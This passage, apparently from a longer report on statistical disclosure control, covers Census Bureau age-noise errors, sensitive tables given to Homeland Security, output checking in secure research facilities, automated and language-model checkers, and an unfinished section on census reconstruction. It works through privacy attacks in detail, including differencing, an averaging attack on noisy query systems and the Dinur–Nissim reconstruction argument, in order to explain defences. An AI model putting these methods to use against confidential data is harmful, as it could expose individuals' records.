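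The Bureau had told users little about its methods beforehand. Zayatz (2005) wrote in *Disclosure Avoidance Practices and Research at the U.S. Census Bureau* that staff added noise to ages in households of ten or more people, and to a few other variables by procedures that the Bureau did not disclose. That description gave researchers no reason to doubt the age of a 65-year-old living with a spouse.

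The Bureau could have used a less secretive method. Before releasing the 2000 files, it had considered grouping the ages of people over 65 instead of giving single years. Researchers objected strongly, and one said that grouping would be "disastrous" for studies of the oldest people. The Bureau kept single years. Because of the errors, Alexander and colleagues later advised researchers to treat everyone aged 65 and over as one group. Grouping would also have removed the detail, but researchers would have known that it was missing.

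Outsiders could find the error only because the Bureau had published other figures from the same records without the distortion. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, had no published totals to compare, so Alexander and colleagues had to rely on an implausible jump in the ratio of men to women at 65. A smaller error, or one that affected both sexes equally, would have been much harder to notice.

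The argument for secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker who knows exactly how staff altered the ages may be able to reverse some of the changes, but it did not justify leaving the errors in place. The Bureau said in its 2008 note that re-releasing the census files with a modified technique would pose a disclosure risk. It nevertheless released corrected ages for the 2006 survey in December 2009 and for the other census and community survey files a year later, according to *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, a notice from IPUMS, a project that distributes census microdata. Almost all the ages of 65 and over had changed, which suggests that the Bureau had estimated new ones.

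Alexander and colleagues had also proposed that the Bureau give researchers a new set of weights, the numbers that determine how much each record counts. The Bureau could set the weight to zero for every household with an altered age, and for some unaffected households too, so that nobody could tell which records had been wrong. Researchers would lose part of the sample but could trust the rest.

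In March 2010, a Census Bureau programme told users that the errors affected only the public files, not the underlying data (Census Bureau, 2010). But in the Current Population Survey, the altered ages had also gone into the internal files that the Bureau used for its own reports, according to IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files*. The Bureau decided not to replace the 147 files it had published from that survey, because the effect on income and poverty estimates was small. Researchers who needed the true ages could find them in its secure facilities.

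The board must approve public microdata files, and these files had errors for several years in a row. The board's procedures were designed to find files that reveal too much, so a file that is wrong about everyone over 65 can easily pass.

### Tables that identified nobody

In August 2002, the Bureau gave US customs officials a table of cities with at least 10,000 people, of whom at least 1,000 had Arab ancestry. In December 2003, it gave them a second table, more than a thousand pages long, which counted people of Arab ancestry by ZIP code and divided them into groups such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Palestinian. By then the customs service was part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The public found out in July 2004, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request.

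According to the Bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, the request came from a junior Homeland Security employee who could not get the figures from the Bureau's public website. A junior employee at the Bureau produced the table in response (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007, *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*).

Four months after sending the second table, a Bureau analyst emailed to ask what it was for, because superiors had begun asking. A customs official replied that it would help decide which languages to use on airport signs about declaring currency. The emails are in EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*. El-Badry and Swanson did not find this convincing. Airport signs do not require figures by ZIP code, and the two cite census data showing that 98% of Arab Americans spoke fluent English.

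Kincannon defended the tables, saying they were entirely legal, revealed nothing about any individual, and used data already on the Bureau's website. The deputy director said the Bureau had to provide information to other federal agencies. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, replied that no law appeared to have required the Bureau to provide this information.

The Bureau's history made matters worse. During the Second World War, the War Department had used the Bureau's statistics to help round up more than 120,000 Japanese Americans for internment. A previous director apologised for this in 2000, two years before the first customs table.

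A gap in the procedure was one reason nobody stopped the request. The Bureau had reviewed special tabulations only when the customer paid for them, as American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release* explains. Most government agencies did not pay, so most of their requests went through without review.

Closing that gap might not have been enough. As Zayatz had explained in 2005, the Bureau treated anything it gave to one outside user as public and could not refuse the same data to another. The board therefore had to ask whether a table could identify someone, regardless of who had requested it. These tables probably could not identify anyone. People feared that a law enforcement agency would use them to decide which neighbourhoods to watch, which it could do without knowing anyone's name. Title 13 protects particular people and businesses, but not ethnic groups.

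The Bureau also could not stop publishing figures about ethnic groups, because federal laws and court decisions require data on race and ancestry. The advisory committee that complained about the tables acknowledged this in its resolution.

From August 2004, the Bureau instead required a senior executive to approve any special tabulation for a law enforcement or intelligence agency if it involved a "sensitive population", a term that included children, non-citizens, prisoners, people with limited English and small minority groups. All special tabulations also had to go through the same review, whether or not the customer paid. The policy allowed the Bureau to keep producing these tabulations for law enforcement with approval, although El-Badry and Swanson describe it as ending such help.

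Karen Narasaki, who led an Asian American legal organisation, wrote to Kincannon that raising the level of review was not enough. Narasaki wanted strict criteria and a presumption against sharing, because without clear criteria a senior official could approve the same table a junior one had. In November 2004 the advisory committee called for further safeguards and suggested a chief privacy officer, and the Bureau appointed its first in March 2005.

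El-Badry and Swanson wanted to go further and add one or two people from outside the federal government to the policy committee above the board. El-Badry had represented Arab Americans on the advisory committee and felt personally betrayed by the episode. The two also argued that the tables would make people less willing to answer the census. They had no measurement of this effect and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study it.

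The Census Bureau now tells customers on its *Custom Tabulations* page that it will publish their identity and a description of what they ordered. Nearly two years passed before anyone outside the government knew that the first customs table existed.

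## Human output checking in secure research facilities

Researchers in a secure research facility see the records behind their results, unlike people who order custom tables from the Census Bureau. Staff at most facilities therefore read every result before it leaves, a review known as *output checking*. At the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), whose facility supports more than 800 projects, two people independently check every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*.

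### One request from start to finish

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Center Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a handbook for researchers in the Bureau's secure facilities, sets out the US rules. Suppose a researcher there has studied 1,204 food and drink companies across the country, including the four breweries from the earlier example, which have combined sales of $148 million. The researcher wants to publish average sales for all 1,204 companies and also for the 1,200 that remain without the breweries, since brewing is an unusual business.

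The researcher writes a memo describing each sample and prepares two sets of files. One contains the results for release. The other contains *support files*, which give the reviewers the exact number of companies behind each figure and the calculations for the p% rule. The Bureau tells researchers the secret value of p only if they need to know it. (The handbook's prose states the rule backwards, so that it would flag the safe totals, but the formula below it is correct.)

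The memo must also list every *implicit sample*, a group that a reader could isolate by subtracting one sample from another. Here, that group is the four breweries. They meet the general minimum of three companies, but if p is 10 they again fail the p% rule, so the researcher can't release both averages. If the study had covered a single state and used tax data, the minimum would have been 10 companies, and the breweries would have failed that too.

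Rounding gives some extra protection. The Bureau rounds counts of this size to the nearest 100 and averages to four significant digits. If the 1,200 other companies average $20 million in sales, the average for all 1,204 is $20.06 million, and both counts appear as 1,200. A reader who multiplies and subtracts gets $72 million for the breweries instead of the actual $148 million. The handbook still requires the implicit sample to pass.

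Other rules cover less obvious ways to reveal a company's data:

- A median is usually one company's actual figure, so the researcher has to replace it with the average of at least 11 companies around the middle.
- The researcher can write that an effect is "positive and statistically significant" after little more than a check of the sample size. Writing that unpublished results "are similar" requires the full set of support files, because it tells readers roughly what the hidden numbers are.
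- Reviewers also read program code, where a comment such as "Only a few observations were dropped here" can give something away.

An administrator at the research centre helps the researcher complete the request, then sends it to a disclosure avoidance officer at headquarters. The officer can approve it, ask for revisions or refer it to the Disclosure Review Board. The officer must refer it if the researcher has asked for more than 5,000 estimates from the same or closely related samples, or if there are fewer than 30 companies for each estimate. With 1,204 companies, the second limit allows 40 estimates without referral. An average and its margin of error count as one estimate, but a smooth curve drawn through 40 points counts as 40, the whole allowance.

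The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) sets out a similar process for health and social care data in Northern Ireland, with a higher minimum of 10 people. Researchers must supply a table of counts showing that at least 10 people contributed to each average and each point on a graph, even if they don't want to publish the table. Staff reject anything unclear, and the researcher must resubmit it. They investigate hidden spreadsheet tabs, or text in the same colour as its background, as a possible breach. Clearance can take up to 20 working days for final results and five for a conference abstract.

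### Fixed limits or judgement

Checkers could apply the minimum count of 10 in two ways. Under *rules-based* review, a table passes if every count is at least 10 and fails otherwise. Under *principles-based* review, 10 is a default, and the checker can accept a lower count or require a higher one if there is a good reason.

Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, argue for the principles-based approach, which Ritchie helped to develop at the ONS. They use invented medical tables to show that a fixed limit can block a safe table and pass one that reveals a count below the limit. If the minimum count is three, a table that shows two diabetic men without a certain genetic marker fails, even if nobody could identify the men. Another table passes because it gives only group sizes and percentages, but it shows that 90% of 20 diabetic men don't have the marker, so anyone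 can work out that two do.

A third table divides people by diabetes diagnosis and body mass index. All 20 diabetic men are in the two heaviest groups, 3 in one and 17 in the other. Every count above zero is at least three, so the table passes. But anyone who knows that a particular man is diabetic and in the data can infer that he is overweight or obese. Raising the minimum to 20 would not solve this, because all the men in a larger diabetic group could also be overweight or obese.

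Alves and Ritchie say the problem with a fixed limit is that it must be both high enough to protect people and low enough to let useful results out. A principles-based facility can set a high limit, commonly 10, because researchers can ask for exceptions. They have to show that the result is safe and that it matters to their work, and they can't ask often. A checker can also refuse a result that meets the limit.

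Adding detail to a rule can make it harder to apply. When Ritchie tried to make a 17-word threshold rule cover the difficult cases, it grew to 47 words, needed a specialist to interpret it and was easy for a determined researcher to dispute.

Agencies have practical reasons to prefer fixed rules. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, says fixed rules help keep decisions consistent over time and between teams. Researchers know in advance what will pass. Staff need less statistical training and spend no time negotiating, and the agency can easily explain the rules to data suppliers. Fixed rules also help junior checkers withstand pressure from senior researchers.

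Alves and Ritchie dispute the point about cost. In 2010, the principles-based ONS facility handled about 2,000 requests with five checkers, who were each on duty one day a week and reported spending two to three hours of that day checking. That comes to roughly 15 to 20 minutes per request. People who ran the facility have also said that checking about ten requests a day took no more than half an hour in total, so these figures are only rough guides. Alves and Ritchie acknowledge that some rules-based systems are also very efficient and that nobody has properly compared the two approaches.

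Few facilities follow either model strictly. Alves and Ritchie found that almost all rules-based organisations make informal exceptions. They accept that this approach can be cheap to run, but say it has the main problems of both models. Checkers still have no authority to block a harmful result that meets the rules, researchers can't predict the outcome, and every checker needs the skills to handle an exception. The US system avoids some of these problems by making its exceptions official. Officers can't waive a rule, but the board can grant exemptions. Officers can refuse a median that meets all the requirements, or send any request that worries them to the board.

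### Safe and unsafe statistics

Checkers could save time if they knew that some kinds of result were always harmless. Derrick, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC*, give three questions for deciding this:

1. Is the statistic risky if it covers very few people or includes an extreme value?
2. Could someone learn anything by comparing it with the same statistic for one more person?
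3. Does this type of statistic carry any other reasonable risk?

If all three answers are no, the statistic is *safe*. The classification depends on the formula, so it should hold for any dataset. An average is *unsafe* because an average over one person is that person's value, and comparing two averages can expose a person included in only one of them. A checker may still release an unsafe statistic after examining the specific case.

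A regression coefficient is the standard example of a safe statistic. It estimates how much one quantity varies with another, such as how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling. When the regression covers hundreds of people, almost everyone's actual earnings lie off the estimated line, so the line doesn't reveal them.

There are two exceptions. The first is a regression with too few people. Suppose it covers one person with 10 years of schooling who earns £30,000 and another with 14 years who earns £40,000. The line passes through both points exactly:

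earnings = £5,000 + £2,500 × years of schooling

Anyone who knows how long either person spent at school can calculate that person's earnings. Checkers therefore look at the *degrees of freedom*, the number of observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. Here there are 2 − 2 = 0. The Honest Broker Service requires more than 10.

The second exception is a regression that uses only categories, such as sex and region, and includes every combination of them. Its coefficients reproduce the average for each group, so it needs the same checks as a table of those averages.

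The U.S. Census Bureau is more cautious than Derrick and colleagues, who say that a category with a single member does not make regression coefficients disclosive. If a researcher reports the coefficient for a category, such as foreign-owned companies, the Bureau requires the support files to show how many companies are in it. A regression with a separate coefficient for one company will fit that company exactly. Someone who has all the coefficients and knows the company's other characteristics can then calculate the figure that the regression was meant to explain. Few attackers would have all of that information, so the disagreement is partly about how much an attacker might know.

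The theory is also incomplete. Derrick and colleagues sorted statistics into 14 classes and rated six safe, five unsafe and three unknown. They considered only four of these judgements well established. One of the provisional "safe" ratings is for smoothed graphs of how values are distributed, but the US handbook shows such a graph in which a small bump reveals a single company with a value of 9.

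### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

Alves and Ritchie also sort requests by the kind of attention they need, using categories adapted from factory management. The shares are rough estimates.

| Type | Share of outputs | Example | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A simple table with large counts, or regression coefficients | A program, or junior staff following rules |
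| Repeater | 10–20% | A scatter plot, or a table with a count below the limit | Someone who knows the data and has practical experience of disclosure risk |
| Stranger | 1–2% | A type of statistic that the facility has never seen | An expert, who also writes guidance for next time |
| Alien | No estimate | Individual records or video | A manager, who decides whether the facility should handle such things at all |

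Strict rules work well for runners, which are routine outputs. A researcher who wants an exception turns a runner into a repeater, a familiar output that needs some judgment, and has to wait longer, so most will ask only when the result matters. A type of output should count as a stranger, or unfamiliar, only the first time a facility reviews it. After the first box plot, for example, the facility can treat all later ones as repeaters.

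Researchers could do some of this sorting themselves by submitting their simple results separately. In *Setting up output checking processes*, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend trying this, but they knew of no facility that required it.

### What facilities have measured

The most detailed figures come from OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers responded to 49% within two days and to 91% within seven. These times run only to the first response, so a researcher who had to revise the results waited longer.

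For 75 requests, the checkers recorded how long they spent. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. The few that took longer accounted for nearly a third of the checkers' time, which fits Alves and Ritchie's advice to keep experts free for difficult cases. The workload also grew, from fewer than 10 requests a month in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022.

To save time, the ONS now checks results only once, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. Facilities used to make a quick check before researchers took results out of the facility and a fuller one before publication. Green and colleagues found that many had made the first check stricter over time, so they were in effect doing the same work twice. They also warn against generous deadlines, because response times tend to grow to fill them.

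There is much less evidence about whether checkers make the right decisions. The ONS facility kept no count of refusals in its early years, although its staff believed they refused about 5% of requests. Periodic reviews of about twenty checkers over seven years found only slight differences between them. Researchers thought one checker was more lenient than the rest, but when five checkers, including that one, independently assessed the same output, they agreed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single output, and the people who reported it favoured the principles-based approach.

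A low refusal rate could mean that researchers submit safe results or that checkers miss unsafe ones. Agreement among checkers doesn't settle the question, since five people with the same training may all overlook the same problem. A facility could test its checkers by adding outputs with known faults to the queue and counting how many they catch. None of the figures above come from such a test.

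Green and colleagues say there is little agreement on what facilities should measure. They suggest, among other measures, counting the outputs that one checker passes and a second stops. They prefer the second checker to look only at what the first has passed, which saves time, but they acknowledge that the second may then be overconfident. They also worry about excessive caution, since blocking a harmless result may annoy a researcher but releasing a harmful one may cause a breach. Because the decisions are subjective, managers can't easily tell when staff are being too strict.

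Confirmed breaches would be the most direct evidence that output checking fails, but Green and colleagues say there is little evidence so far that disclosure from a research output has had a serious impact. That may be because checking works, because honest research rarely reveals much about individuals, or because nobody notices when it does.

### Risk from other people's results

In the earlier village example, two average earnings figures revealed that one resident earned £300,000. A checker who receives both averages in one request can do the subtraction. If two researchers on different projects each ask for one, perhaps a year apart, the checker who approves the second may not know about the first.

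*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, calls this problem unsolvable in theory because a result could be unsafe in combination with any other result, including future ones. Even checking only past results soon becomes impractical. If a facility has released 10,000 outputs, checking a new one against each of them takes 10,000 comparisons, against every pair about 50 million, and against every group of three about 167 billion.

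Facilities decide which past results are worth checking, such as recent work by the same researcher or the agency's own tables from the same data. The US handbook asks researchers to look for implicit samples in other projects too. It says that researchers may not be able to know about every earlier release, but they must at least keep track of their own.

The limits of 5,000 estimates and 30 companies per estimate are a rough way to control this accumulated risk without comparing every result. They apply cumulatively, so a researcher can't avoid them by splitting up a request, and the Bureau may reject requests from anyone who tries. A corrected version of an old estimate also counts as a new one. But the totals cover only related requests on the same or similar samples, so two unrelated teams could each stay within the limits while together releasing far more about the same companies than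 the limits were meant to allow.

### Training and sanctions

Checkers have less to catch if researchers know what a safe result looks like. Researchers also know things that checkers can't see in a finished table, such as whether one company dominates a total. OpenSAFELY requires all its users to take the ONS's Safe Researcher Training, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). Researchers surveyed for Welpton's *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (2025) said that such training helped them prepare results for release, but their opinions don't show how many mistakes it prevents.

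Elsewhere, training varies widely. In 2020, Green, Ritchie and Smith found that in Europe only the UK and the Netherlands appeared to run regular, compulsory face-to-face courses. The Dutch facility also asks researchers a question about security or disclosure control when they log in, and delays access if they get it wrong.

Clear, simple results pass review faster, which gives researchers one incentive to follow the training. When researchers keep submitting poor work, Green and colleagues recommend informal coaching first, then suspending their access until they retrain. The ONS facility sent fewer than five of its more than 800 trained researchers back for retraining in seven years. The Honest Broker Service can penalise researchers who deliberately try to smuggle out hidden data, and possibly their institutions.

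Some facilities rely almost entirely on researchers. According to Green, Ritchie and Smith, Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers but only a random selection from others, while Sweden and the European Central Bank checked nothing. The central bank asked researchers to accept permanent responsibility for any harm their results might cause, even by accident. Green and colleagues advise against relying this heavily on researchers, because researchers make mistakes. They say a facility that lacks the resources to check outputs should put more of the protection into the data.

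## Automated checkers and query systems

Output checkers spend much of their time on routine work, such as looking for small counts, that a computer can do faster. Organisations have handed this work to software in two ways. Some use a program to test each result but leave the decision to a person. Others let people query the data directly, with no one checking the results, and rely on the system to restrict or slightly alter its answers.

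### How ACRO and SACRO check a result

ACRO is a free software package that tests results while a researcher is producing them. Its companion, the SACRO viewer, shows the tests to the checker who makes the decision. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two work together.

Suppose a researcher wants a table of organisations' average grant income by year and type of grant. In Python, the usual command is crosstab. The researcher types acro.crosstab instead and leaves everything else the same. Versions for the statistical software R and Stata also add a prefix to familiar commands.

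ACRO intercepts the command and runs it on the confidential data. It also builds a table of the same shape for each test, such as one containing the number of organisations behind each average. ACRO then compares every cell with limits the facility has set. By default, a cell fails if it has fewer than 10 contributors, if the two largest account for more than 90% of the total, or if it breaks the p% rule with p at 10. The four breweries from the earlier example would fail all three tests.

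The table in Preen and colleagues' example has 24 averages, one for each of four types of grant in each of six years. Seven fail, because one type of grant has too few recipients in all six years and another breaks the p% rule in 2010. The researcher immediately sees which test each cell failed and an overall mark of pass, fail or review.

ACRO sends a result for review if its tests might not make sense for that result, for instance because some amounts are negative. If one company makes a profit of £10 million and another loses £9 million, their total is £1 million. The first company's profit is 1,000% of that total, so a dominance limit of 90% is not meaningful.

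If a table fails, the researcher can redesign it, drop it, have ACRO blank the failing cells, or request an exception by giving a written reason. At the end of the session, ACRO prompts the researcher for a reason for any failed result that still lacks one, then saves the results with a report on the tests.

The checker opens these files in the viewer, which highlights the failing cells in red and shows the researcher's comments and ACRO's recommendation. The checker approves or rejects each result and can add comments, for example when overriding the recommendation. The viewer then packages only the approved files for release.

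*Quantitative Data* explains that a program given only a finished table needs someone to describe what the numbers are, which can take longer than checking the table by hand. ACRO avoids this by testing results during the analysis, when it already has the data and the command. An older program, tauArgus, does work on finished tables, using a description that staff write for each one. Writing these descriptions is worthwhile for an agency that publishes the same tables every year, but researchers are always making new tables.

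### What the software cannot judge

A pass from ACRO means only that a result has met the minimum tests that staff would otherwise run by hand. Some remaining questions depend on what the numbers mean. A table showing that nobody in a district earns more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, but a zero for cancer of an organ among people born without it reveals nothing. ACRO treats zeros as disclosive by default, so a person has to recognise the harmless ones.

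For regressions, ACRO checks only the degrees of freedom. One of Preen and colleagues' examples has 811 records and four coefficients, which leaves 807 degrees of freedom, far above the minimum of 10. ACRO does not yet check how many people are in each category, so a regression that uses only categories could pass even if it reveals one person's figure. Researchers can also submit types of result that ACRO does not support, and the viewer displays these without automated tests.

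The largest gap is differencing, because ACRO tests each result separately. In the grants example, suppose the researcher asks for total grant income instead of averages. ACRO blanks the failing cells and recalculates the yearly totals without them, so that nobody can find a missing figure by subtracting along the row. But the researcher might also request a table of total grant income by year alone. Those totals include every type of grant, and they pass because enough organisations contribute to them. In five of the six years, the first table is missing only one cell, so subtracting its yearly total from the one in the second table gives the hidden figure exactly.

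Preen and colleagues explain that ACRO does not check for differencing between results because facilities often lack clear rules for comparing them, and because ACRO runs when each result is produced, without access to the others. They are looking into ways to flag possible differencing within a single session. tauArgus can already check for it across several tables, but only if staff have described all of them. For now, ACRO users depend on a checker who knows what else the facility has released.

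### What the pilots found

The English health-records platform OpenSAFELY and four Scottish facilities known as safe havens helped to develop the tools in 2023. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a case study from one of the four, the Grampian Data Safe Haven. Staff there ran the software on past projects, using real code and results that people had already checked. They concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker at spotting potential problems.

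The case study doesn't report how many results the staff tested or how many problems either the software or the people missed. Past decisions are also a limited benchmark, since a program could match them perfectly and still miss everything the original checkers missed. The staff had to install the software in a separate environment because their main one restricted the use of Python. The software also didn't cover some of the more complex analyses that researchers run in R.

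Trials elsewhere ran into similar problems. Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild* describes users whose statistical software was too old to run the tool. Others used a common Stata command that turns categories into yes-or-no variables and runs a regression in one step. ACRO could not interpret it, so they had to do the two steps separately.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its own pilot in March 2025. According to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*, the Python version and the viewer worked in the ONS's secure facility, but the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems. The 14-month project was meant to compare the software with manual checking. DARE UK's project summary, *SOAR*, lists this comparison among its topics but doesn't give the results. The UK Data Service, which runs another large facility, scheduled a similar trial for August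 2025 to October 2026 (UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes its aims).

None of these accounts includes a measurement of the time saved. Smith and colleagues left that for later work, and suggested counting how many requests facilities reject and asking whether the service has become faster. Checkers may save only a modest amount of time, since a few slow requests took up a large share of their time at OpenSAFELY, and those are probably the ones that need judgement. Researchers may gain more, because they can fix a failing table straight away instead of waiting days for a rejection. Checking can take more than ten days at some of the busier facilities.

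According to *Quantitative Data*, all the UK's secure facilities for social science and most of those for public health plan to use the software anyway.

### What automation may decide

In October 2023, the project published principles for using such software, and the ONS, Public Health Scotland and several other organisations signed up to them. Under SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), software first grades each result green, amber or red, but may not release it. At least one person must then check the result, whatever its grade.

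Facilities may decide how strict the limits are and whether the software blanks or rounds figures automatically. They may also use one human checker instead of the usual two. This could save a lot of work, but software is not a direct replacement for a second person. A second checker might remember clearing a related table last month, while ACRO has no record of it.

Members of the public who took part in the project's discussions wanted checkers to concentrate as hard on a green report as on any other. They had good reason, because a green grade can mean either that the software found no problem or that it found one and dealt with it, for example by blanking a cell. As the grants example shows, a table with blanked cells that is safe by itself can be unsafe when read alongside another table.

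The statement also says facilities should test any system thoroughly on varied data before adopting it, then monitor the errors of both the software and the staff. One suggested measure is how often the first checker stops a result.

All of this applies to software with fixed rules that a person can read and edit. The statement does not classify such software as AI, but it acknowledges that later systems might use AI and asks facilities to consider public concerns about its use.

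### Language models as checkers

CASD, a French secure facility, uses machine learning to warn its checkers about risky results. It introduced the first version in 2023 and trained it on its experts' past decisions to accept or refuse requests. That version gave one prediction for a whole group of files. *An Efficient Semi-automated Data Export Checking System to Avoid Confidential Data Leakage* (2025) describes a newer version that splits each file into text, images and tables and gives a prediction for every file. Predicting file by file gives the model more examples to learn from and shows the checker which file to look at.

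*Enhancing Statistical Disclosure Control using Large Language Models* (Rigaud, 2025) describes adding a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the files and supply information that the earlier system lacked. For example, the language model identifies which column of a table contains the number of people, so that the system can check those numbers against the minimum. It also works out whether a file contains program code, data or ordinary text, and whether a person could read it. The separate model that rates the risk uses these findings, and an expert reviews anything that triggers an alert.

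CASD's design uses the language model to work out what each number in a finished file represents. Fixed rules handle this task badly because researchers label their columns in many different ways. ACRO avoids the problem by running during the analysis, but researchers have to change their commands. CASD's approach requires no changes from researchers, but if the language model mistakes a column of percentages for counts, the system could apply the wrong test.

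Rigaud considered the 2023 system promising but said its "precision could improve". Accuracy figures for any such system can be misleading. If a facility refuses 5% of requests, a program that accepts everything will agree with the checkers 95% of the time but catch no unsafe results. A more useful test would measure how many of the unsafe results the program caught and how many of its warnings were false alarms. Even then, a test that takes its correct answers from past decisions will count as safe any kind of unsafe result that the checkers routinely missed.

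Other developers have automated different parts of the work. *From COACH to COACH+* (2025) describes a system that combines machine learning with human checkers and uses an image-recognition network to assess whether plots are safe to release. The R package sdcMicro, which protects microdata, uses a language model to suggest ways to anonymise a file. According to sdcMicro's *AI-assisted anonymization*, the model receives only the names, types and categories of the variables, not the records.

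A language model that checks research results can't work under that restriction, because it has to read the numbers. If the facility sent them to an outside company's model, results would leave the facility before anyone had approved them, so the facility would need to run the model inside its own secure environment.

### When nobody looks

Some systems have no checker. DataSHIELD, for example, lets researchers analyse sensitive data remotely without seeing the records. They can use only a restricted set of commands, and fixed rules determine which results they get. Preen and colleagues point out that some of these rules are looser than normal practice. DataSHIELD allows minimum and maximum values, which facilities usually prohibit because a maximum is often one person's actual figure.

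The Australian Bureau of Statistics offers a much wider group of users an online query system, TableBuilder, for designing their own tables from census data. The system adds a small random error to the counts before showing them. It can't generate a new error each time, because a user could then repeat a query and average out the errors.

TableBuilder avoids this by basing the error it adds on the people in the count. Each person's record has a permanent random number, called a key. To answer a query, the system adds up the keys of everyone in the cell and uses the result to look up an adjustment in a fixed table. The same group of people always gets the same adjustment, however the user describes it. If two groups differ by one person, their keys add up to different numbers, so their adjustments usually differ too. A user who subtracts one count from the other can't tell how much of the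 difference is real.

Asghar and Kaafar (2020) found a way around this in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*. An attacker can ask different sets of questions whose true answers add up to the same number. Suppose a town has 40 nurses, and the system changes every count by a whole number from −2 to 2, each equally likely. Asking for the number of nurses always gives the same answer, perhaps 42. But the attacker can divide the nurses into two groups, ask for the number in each and add the answers.

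| How the attacker divides the nurses | True counts | Answers | Sum of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 and 18 | 23 and 16 | 39 |
| Under 40, and 40 or over | 15 and 25 | 17 and 25 | 42 |
| Renters and everyone else | 11 and 29 | 10 and 30 | 40 |
| Born in Australia and born abroad | 31 and 9 | 29 and 9 | 38 |

The groups contain different people, so each division produces new errors. The average of the four sums is 39.75, which rounds to the true count of 40.

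Four divisions will not always be enough, but the attacker can calculate how many are needed. Each error has a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2. The sum of two answers has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation, or typical error, is 2. Averaging m such sums reduces the typical error to 2/√m. With 64 divisions, which take 128 queries, the typical error is 0.25, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 95% of the time.

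Larger errors slow the attack but do not prevent it. If the system changed counts by up to 5 instead of 2, the attacker would need five times as many queries, or 640, for the same accuracy. The attacker would also have little difficulty finding enough ways to divide the group, because a census question with 10 possible answers can split people into two groups in 511 ways. Some of these splits will be useless, because such systems may withhold very small counts or return zero for them. Asghar and Kaafar also showed that an attacker can discover the maximum size of the error, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

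Recovering exact counts is dangerous because it lets an attacker use differencing again, even though knowing that a town has exactly 40 nurses harms nobody by itself.

An agency could watch for suspicious sequences of queries, but that would put people, or at least a monitoring program, back into the process. Otherwise it has to limit how much the system reveals in total. A limit for each user is not enough, because several people can pool their answers and one person can open several accounts. The limit has to cover every answer from the dataset, and the size of the errors has to depend on how many answers there will be. A privacy-loss budget is one way to set such a limit.

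The U.S. Census Bureau's secure facilities also limit the number of estimates, but a researcher who needs more can make a case to the Disclosure Review Board. If a public query system has no staff to judge requests, it has to reject every question after its users reach the limit, however harmless or important the question is.

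## The reconstruction of the 2010 Census from its published tables

A national census publishes so many figures that together they can reveal too much, even if nobody can query the data. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census, nearly 500 for every person counted. Many of them describe single *census blocks*, the smallest areas the Bureau uses. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, and some had only one person.

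The Bureau protected these tables mainly by *swapping*. Before making any tables, staff exchanged the data of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) report in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* that staff concentrated on people who were unique in their block and swapped more in small blocks. A reader who noticed an unusual person in a block's figures therefore could not be sure that the person lived there.

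The Bureau then released only a 10% sample of the swapped file as public microdata and kept to its usual minimum of 100,000 people for any named area. But it approved block-level tables from the same file with no further protection, because it assumed that adding people up into counts made the data safer. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* by trying to turn the tables back into records.

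### The Dinur and Nissim result

The idea behind the test dates from 2003, when the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone with enough sufficiently accurate answers about a dataset can rebuild nearly all of it.

In the simplest version, a dataset has n people, and each has a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether they have a criminal record. An attacker can pick any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to E. If the attacker has an answer for every possible group, any list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within E is wrong about at most 4E people.

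If w people have a 1 but the list gives them a 0, the true count for this group is w and the list's count is 0. The published answer is within E of both, so w can be at most 2E. The same argument applies to people who have a 0 but are given a 1, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

An attacker could not ask about every group, since 1,000 people can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim therefore proved a second version, in which the attacker asks about randomly chosen groups and needs only moderately more questions than the number of people, n. If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker still recovers almost everyone's value. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so errors of a few dozen would offer little protection.

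*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes how researchers have since used such attacks on Diffix, a commercial query system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. But a census publishes fixed tables and does not answer questions about random groups, so the theorem alone can't show how much of a census an attacker could recover.

### A block solved by hand

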